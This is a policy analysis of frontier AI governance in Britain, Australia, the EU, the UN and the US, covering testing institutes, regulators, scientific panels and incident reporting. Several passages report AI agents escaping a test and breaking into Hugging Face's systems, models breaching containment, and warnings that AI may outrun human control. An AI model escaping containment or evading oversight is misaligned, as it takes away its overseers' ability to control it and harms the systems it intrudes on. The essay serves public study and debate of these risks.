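Narayan's tone changed on 12 October. In a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks they might pose. Most of what he announced, however, was more capability for the state:

- The Institute had kept its access to new models, after talks with the developers and the American government, and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
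- Officials would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 of them in 18 departments.
- The government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as ways to identify and report near misses.

Only the last would change the law, through a bill whose main subjects are essential services such as water and energy.

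In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on the same day, Narayan (2026) compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but these had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

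That is true, but the comparison also weakens his argument. Britain had factory laws in 1832 but no inspectors. The inspectors of 1833 had an Act to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills. In 2026 the AI Security Institute had neither.

Narayan did promise to "legislate wherever necessary". The government had used almost the same words in the House of Lords in February, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026). Ministers still hadn't said what would make a law necessary, although MPs had asked them to in 2024.

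### The committee's ten gaps

In its report of 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the Institute but stated that it "is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that testers see a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the public testers and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

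They identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Australia's plan, which came out eight days earlier, covers some of them.

| Gap | Australia's plan, 10 November | British government's position, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | None announced | General principles, no definitions |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Access still voluntary |
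| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent evaluation | A principle for international agreement |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Security controls at every stage | A principle that people can step in |
| Evidence of safety before release | No explicit requirement | No requirement |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes | A request to developers |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Penalties, but no stated power to halt | None |
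| Safeguards for irreversible release | None announced | None |
| Liability and redress | Will examine a "failure to prevent" offence | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None announced | None |

Australia goes further, but it has left out some of the hardest issues. A regulator that can fine a company but can't stop a release can do little once a developer has put a dangerous model online for anyone to download. A "failure to prevent" offence would punish the company but might not compensate anyone.

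The MPs recommended five approaches: laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. No single approach would be enough. Criminal penalties deter fraudsters, but they don't help when an agent does damage that nobody asked for. A duty on developers covers that case, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and reaching them would take the convention. The risk in recommending all five is that ministers can adopt the easiest part and claim to have made a start.

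The committee also argued that regulation would help growth, because people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. It quoted an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The argument is a good answer to ministers who see safety rules only as a cost, but the estimate doesn't show how much of that gain depends on regulation.

### A warning and a reply

According to the AI Security Institute, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a letter of warning to Prime Minister Andy Burnham eleven days later, on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, in the session that Byrne transcribed. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun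 people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that they saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

The letter undermines Britain's stated reason for waiting. In 2024 ministers expected to legislate once understanding of the risk had matured. The government's own experts have since warned that the technology might advance faster than the methods for controlling it, in which case waiting for that understanding could take too long.

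In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for international action and promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and said the Institute would publish details of new international standards. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a law on frontier developers.

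He did promise to pass the cyber bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible, he added an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. So if an AI agent broke into a British water company, the company would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not.

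Burnham's announcement was not a formal reply to the ten gaps. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so that reply isn't due until January 2027.

Britain has a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement first, because it can't do much alone about models that companies build in America or China. Burnham also said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. But an international agreement would probably take years, and each country would still have to pass a law to enforce it. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with Burnham's principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the companies.

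### What changed ministers' minds

In Australia, changes in political leadership best match the timing of the policy shifts. The government dropped the guardrails after a new minister arrived, although existing law had not become any more adequate. Binding rules returned when the prime minister moved responsibility for AI into his own department. The Medicare incident can't explain their return, because Albanese gave his speech two months before he heard about the incident.

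The incident does help to explain what the rules now contain. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White describes the November plan as the government's response to the incident. In July the specific commitments were about electricity and copyright, but by November there were six duties on security, evaluation and reporting.

New evidence had more influence in Britain, at least on what ministers said. Narayan, who kept his job throughout, went from resisting a bill to warning against reliance on the companies after weeks of reports about AI agents attacking government websites abroad. Burnham cited the Institute's letter and said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

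Australia moved towards regulation before Britain, even though its testing body had barely started and Britain's is one of the best in the world. This suggests that evidence from testers isn't the main thing that moves a government to regulate. One explanation is that it is easier to see what rule is needed after an incident than after a forecast. When a company takes three months to report a break-in, the obvious response is a deadline for reporting, and even OpenAI agreed to one. A prime minister who receives a letter about AI systems that might build their successors has much more to fear, but no specific clause to put in a bill.

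Another explanation is that Britain has more to lose. Its testers depend on the goodwill of American companies for access, and in September they learned how quickly the White House could interrupt it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the Institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Australia had less of this privileged access to protect. Two countries are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

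The public's earlier answers played a smaller part. The Australians who asked for specialist oversight in 2023 got a temporary expert group and a proposal for guardrails. They lost both and have now been promised a regulator. The consultation may have helped by giving officials a ready-made list of duties, but they could also have taken one from European and Californian law, which already required similar things of frontier developers. The Australian government's omissions were mostly things people would notice in their own lives, such as the right to challenge a decision.

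The Australian parliamentary committee heard some of the same concerns again in 2026. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports evidence that employees often feel managers impose AI on them. The committee recommended that employers consult employees before introducing AI. It also wants a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, which could ask ministers how they had responded to the current committee's advice.

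In January 2025, British ministers promised a consultation, but Narayan did not mention it in October. The business committee, rather than ministers, is now inviting evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Australia's new regulator will enforce the duties, and the AI Safety Institute will work with it and provide technical advice. In July, Fraser had argued for giving the Institute itself more money, more independence and stronger powers to hold companies accountable.

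The best reason for a single body is that experts are scarce. If A$7.5 million a year pays for 30 specialists, splitting them evenly between two organisations leaves 15 in each, and both would compete with AI companies to hire more. A regulator without its own experts would struggle to judge whether a developer's safety framework was good. The European Union's AI Office avoids this problem by both testing models and enforcing the law.

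A single body could also choose tests to suit the decisions it has to make. A separate institute might spend a year on an interesting question about deception while the regulator waited to learn whether a particular safeguard worked. The American committee on risk assessment warned about this kind of delay in 1983.

The usual argument for having separate bodies for testing and regulation is that companies will be more open with testers who can't fine them. A second argument is fairness to the company. If the same officials design a test, run it, interpret an ambiguous result and then impose a penalty, they have an interest in defending their own test. A regulator who receives the result from somebody else can ask whether it was sound.

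A separate tester can also keep working if politicians turn against regulation. Britain's institute survived a change of government, a change of name and the abolition of its parent department, perhaps partly because it did not threaten anyone's profits.

A tester can have the power to demand access without the power to punish, though both sides sometimes assume otherwise. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to produce evidence after a crash, but it doesn't assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, licenses airlines and enforces the rules. An airline can't refuse to hand over the flight recorder, and it knows that the investigators won't fine it for what they find.

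Parliament could treat frontier models in the same way, by giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test them before release and leaving penalties to a regulator. That would close the second of the committee's gaps without making the Institute's scientists enforce the law. Companies would still be somewhat guarded with the testers, because any sensible law would require the testers to report serious dangers to the regulator. But companies already have a similar reason to be guarded under voluntary testing, since the Institute shares some findings with other parts of government.

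Australia's bigger difficulty is size. An institute with 30 people can't test every frontier model thoroughly, whoever enforces the rules. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and an Australian regulator would be wise to accept. It would also need some testers of its own, because it would lose the British results if the White House interrupted Britain's access again.

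## How findings pass between researchers, regulators and ministers

In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned that AI development was speeding up. The prime minister read its letter out to MPs within a day, though no law required him to answer it. Countries that give testing and enforcement to separate bodies need the findings to reach the enforcement body, and need someone there to be required to decide what to do about them.

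### Europe's qualified alerts

The European Union has the most formal link between researchers and regulators. Its AI Act created a scientific panel that can require the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, to make a decision within two weeks. The European Commission lists 60 members, mostly academics and including Yoshua Bengio, who serve in a personal capacity for two years. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-led the World Internet Conference report.

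The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can warn the European Commission about a model by sending a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel needs reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The second ground is useful for very capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can then designate such a model as having systemic risk, which gives its developer the same duties as developers of larger models.

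The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Panel members prepare an alert, on their own initiative if they wish.
2. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of the 60, votes to send it.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks don't start until the panel has supplied it.
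4. If the Office wants to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents national governments. If it doesn't, it closes the alert.

The AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert from the scientific panel, but nobody is required to reduce the risk. Article 90 of the EU AI Act says only that the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert (ai-act-law.eu). The Office doesn't have to explain why it closed an alert. It does have to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for a company's documents, which needs the support of only a third of the panel's members.

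Requiring a majority makes frivolous alerts unlikely, but it also means that a biologist who notices something alarming has to persuade 30 colleagues, many of whom work on other subjects. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

The panel doesn't seem to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none. Members were still working out the scope of their first projects, but they had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, including one about every instance in which a model had breached containment.

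This informal help may well achieve more than an alert in the short run, since the companies can hardly ignore the regulator's questions. But if the answers are alarming, the AI Office has no deadline for deciding what to do about them, whereas an alert would set one.

The panel was also appointed late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until the AI Office gained its full powers. The Commission didn't appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel had no one to send alerts for the first ten months. The Office also has few people to receive them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

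### Coordinating offices

Some governments have set up a central office to keep the other groups in touch. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese created Australia's Office of AI in July 2026, he said the government had previously dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector. Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* describes the office's job as coordinating the design of national standards with two ministers, building on work in fields including energy, copyright, online safety and defence.

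Because the Office of AI is in the prime minister's department, it can get officials elsewhere in government to respond. If the AI Safety Institute found that a model could talk teenagers into self-harm, for example, the Office could bring together the people responsible for online safety, health and schools. But the announcement gave the Office no stated power to make any of them act, so each might leave the meeting expecting another to deal with the problem.

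The United States announced something similar on 4 October 2026. The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump had set up an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is well placed to learn about foreign models and attacks but less able to share what he learns, because a regulator or a state attorney general can't easily use a classified finding against a company. A presidential task force also depends on the president for its influence, so its findings lead to action when he wants them to.

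Europe already has several advisory bodies that need to coordinate with one another. Uuk reports that in November the leaders of the scientific panel met both the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, to explore "synergies" between them.

### The UN separates evidence from policy

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created separate institutions for science and policy: a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others discuss what to do about it.

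The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country or organisation. They must disclose conflicts of interest and produce one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they think necessary. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe a danger but can't tell governments which law to pass. The terms of reference also exclude military AI.

The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Governments could therefore take until 2027 to agree that a finding the panel published in 2026 matters, and each would still have to decide whether to legislate.

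The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose members took up their posts in February 2026, published its preliminary report in July. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, says one of the report's main warnings is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded.

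At the launch of the scientists' assessment, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait," in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). Under this arrangement, scientists are supposed to assess the evidence, a political leader to draw a conclusion from it, and governments to decide whether that conclusion is right.

### Should the scientists recommend policies?

The best reason to stop scientists from recommending policies is that more governments will then listen to them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that countries approved the members by 117 votes to two. A panel that could call for a licensing law would be very unlikely to win approval by such a margin. Scientists also have no special authority to decide how much risk people should accept, and a minister who dislikes their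 policy advice may start to doubt their evidence.

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The brief explains that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents, but it did not predict that people would severely lose control.

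Two days later Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and argued for licensing frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He may be right, but few people reading the news would have separated the panel's findings from its co-chair's recommendation. A rule that keeps advice out of the report doesn't keep it from the public, who hear one member's advice instead of something all 40 have argued over.

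The rule also disadvantages governments with few experts of their own. Britain can ask its AI Security Institute what a finding about containment implies for the law, but a ministry with two people working on AI may need the panel to tell it this.

The panel could reasonably compromise by giving conditional advice. For example, it could write that a government that wants to hear about escaped models within a day needs a reporting rule that covers testing as well as released products. Scientists can establish whether that is true, while ministers still decide whether they want to know so quickly. The panel has taken a step towards this by reviewing how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage their risks.

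The European Union deals with the problem by seeking scientific and ethical advice from separate groups. Besides its scientific panel, the Commission has a group of ethics advisers whose job includes recommending policies. A government can therefore reject the ethicists' recommendations without disputing the scientists' findings. The ethics advisers' latest advice on AI is *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism in November 2026.

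### What 24 countries have in place

Qiao and colleagues, who devised the grid for ranking risks by urgency and consequences, also assessed how well prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. They used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and covered six dimensions, including institutions, technical evaluation and international cooperation. The dimensions contain 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.

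Each country receives a grade of S, A, B, C or D on each indicator. Qiao and colleagues describe the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

| What the country needs to do | Share with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Set and update standards | About two-thirds |
| Identify and monitor risks | About two-thirds |
| Coordinate agencies and give regulators a clear role | More than half |
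| Respond to incidents and learn from them | Around 40% |
| Involve and inform the public | Nearly 40% |
| Share information about risks across borders and hold joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Collect reports of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Settle who is responsible for what | About a quarter |
| Limit what AI systems may do once deployed | About a fifth |

Countries do better at tasks that one body can finish alone, such as writing a standard, than at tasks that require information to move from a company to the state or from one state to another. About 16 of the 24 countries monitor risks in a stable way, but only about six have a stable system for hearing about incidents. Countries that monitor risks without such a system presumably rely heavily on published research and the news.

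On laws and policies, a country with a binding AI rule but no recorded investigation or penalty gets a B, which doesn't count as stable. The grade doesn't depend on whether a penalty did any good, so a country that once fined a chatbot company under a weak law could score higher than one with a strong law that nobody has broken yet. Similarly, the evidence on public participation includes consultations, literacy programmes and complaints channels, none of which shows that officials changed anything in response.

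The sample limits the findings too. Thirteen of the countries are rich, and only three are in the lower-middle- or low-income group. Qiao and colleagues count directly applicable EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single regulation can improve the grades of three countries. Those three could be half of the countries with a stable arrangement, since there are only about six.

The writing group comes from Chinese institutions, including Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and China is one of the countries it assessed. The group published its criteria and gave no country an overall score or rank, which leaves less room for favouritism, but it still chose what to measure. It also recorded a "no" whenever it found no evidence, and researchers in Beijing may find Chinese regulations easier to locate than Ethiopian ones. The low figure for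 incident reporting is more believable than most because events in 2026 support it.

### Incident reports and the break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents should be the easiest findings to pass on, because they have already happened and the company knows about them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it is doubtful that either law required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

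Stanciuc cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or about one every 25 seconds. A two-week procedure for considering an alert is too slow to stop an attack at that speed. It can only help prevent later attacks, and only if the regulator knows what happened.

SB 53 didn't cover the incident, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law in August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

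Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) explains that the incident raised doubts in Europe about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act mainly governs products that companies put on the European market, and a model under internal evaluation may not be one yet. OpenAI sent the Commission a report anyway, according to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), an article for a training company. That was to OpenAI's credit, but a less cooperative company could have kept quiet. Even when the law clearly requires a report, the AI Office can decide not to act on it.

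California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, arguing that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A court may punish OpenAI, but the case will probably take a long time and will cover only that company's conduct. Other developers are running similar tests now, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems.

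### Problems that no body owns

Nobody had clear responsibility for the break-in because governments usually treat testing as the safe stage before a release, and most legal duties apply to what companies launch rather than to dangerous tests. British MPs have since listed this gap, and Australia's proposed duties would partly close it, so someone may soon be responsible for such tests in at least one country.

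Responsibility is also unclear when several companies build one AI agent. Suppose a plumber uses an agent to send invoices, and it emails his customers' bank details to a stranger. One company trained the model, another connected it to email, and the plumber gave it access to his files. Qiao and colleagues think responsibility should depend on who actually controlled the model, the connections and the permissions. That is a good rule when one of them made an obvious mistake, but it helps less when each part was reasonable and the harm came from a combination that no one had tested.

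Much of this work deliberately excludes military AI. The UN panel is not allowed to assess it, understandably, since few governments would let an international panel examine their weapons. Qiao and colleagues also leave it out, though they acknowledge that it matters. But a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an army's, and the civilian experts studying the risk to banks have no instructions to warn anyone about the risk to armies.

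Statistical agencies and research institutes measure job losses, and ministers have the power to pay for retraining. But ministers don't have to decide whether to use that power when losses reach a particular figure.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the initiative, and 20 more countries have signed it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Either body could help a country such as Australia learn sooner about cross-border incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into its systems.

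Another monitor would be more useful if governments had to respond to it. The EU's two-week deadline is a good start, and a duty to publish the reasons for closing an alert would take very little extra work. Ministers could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to say so early enough to change their minds.
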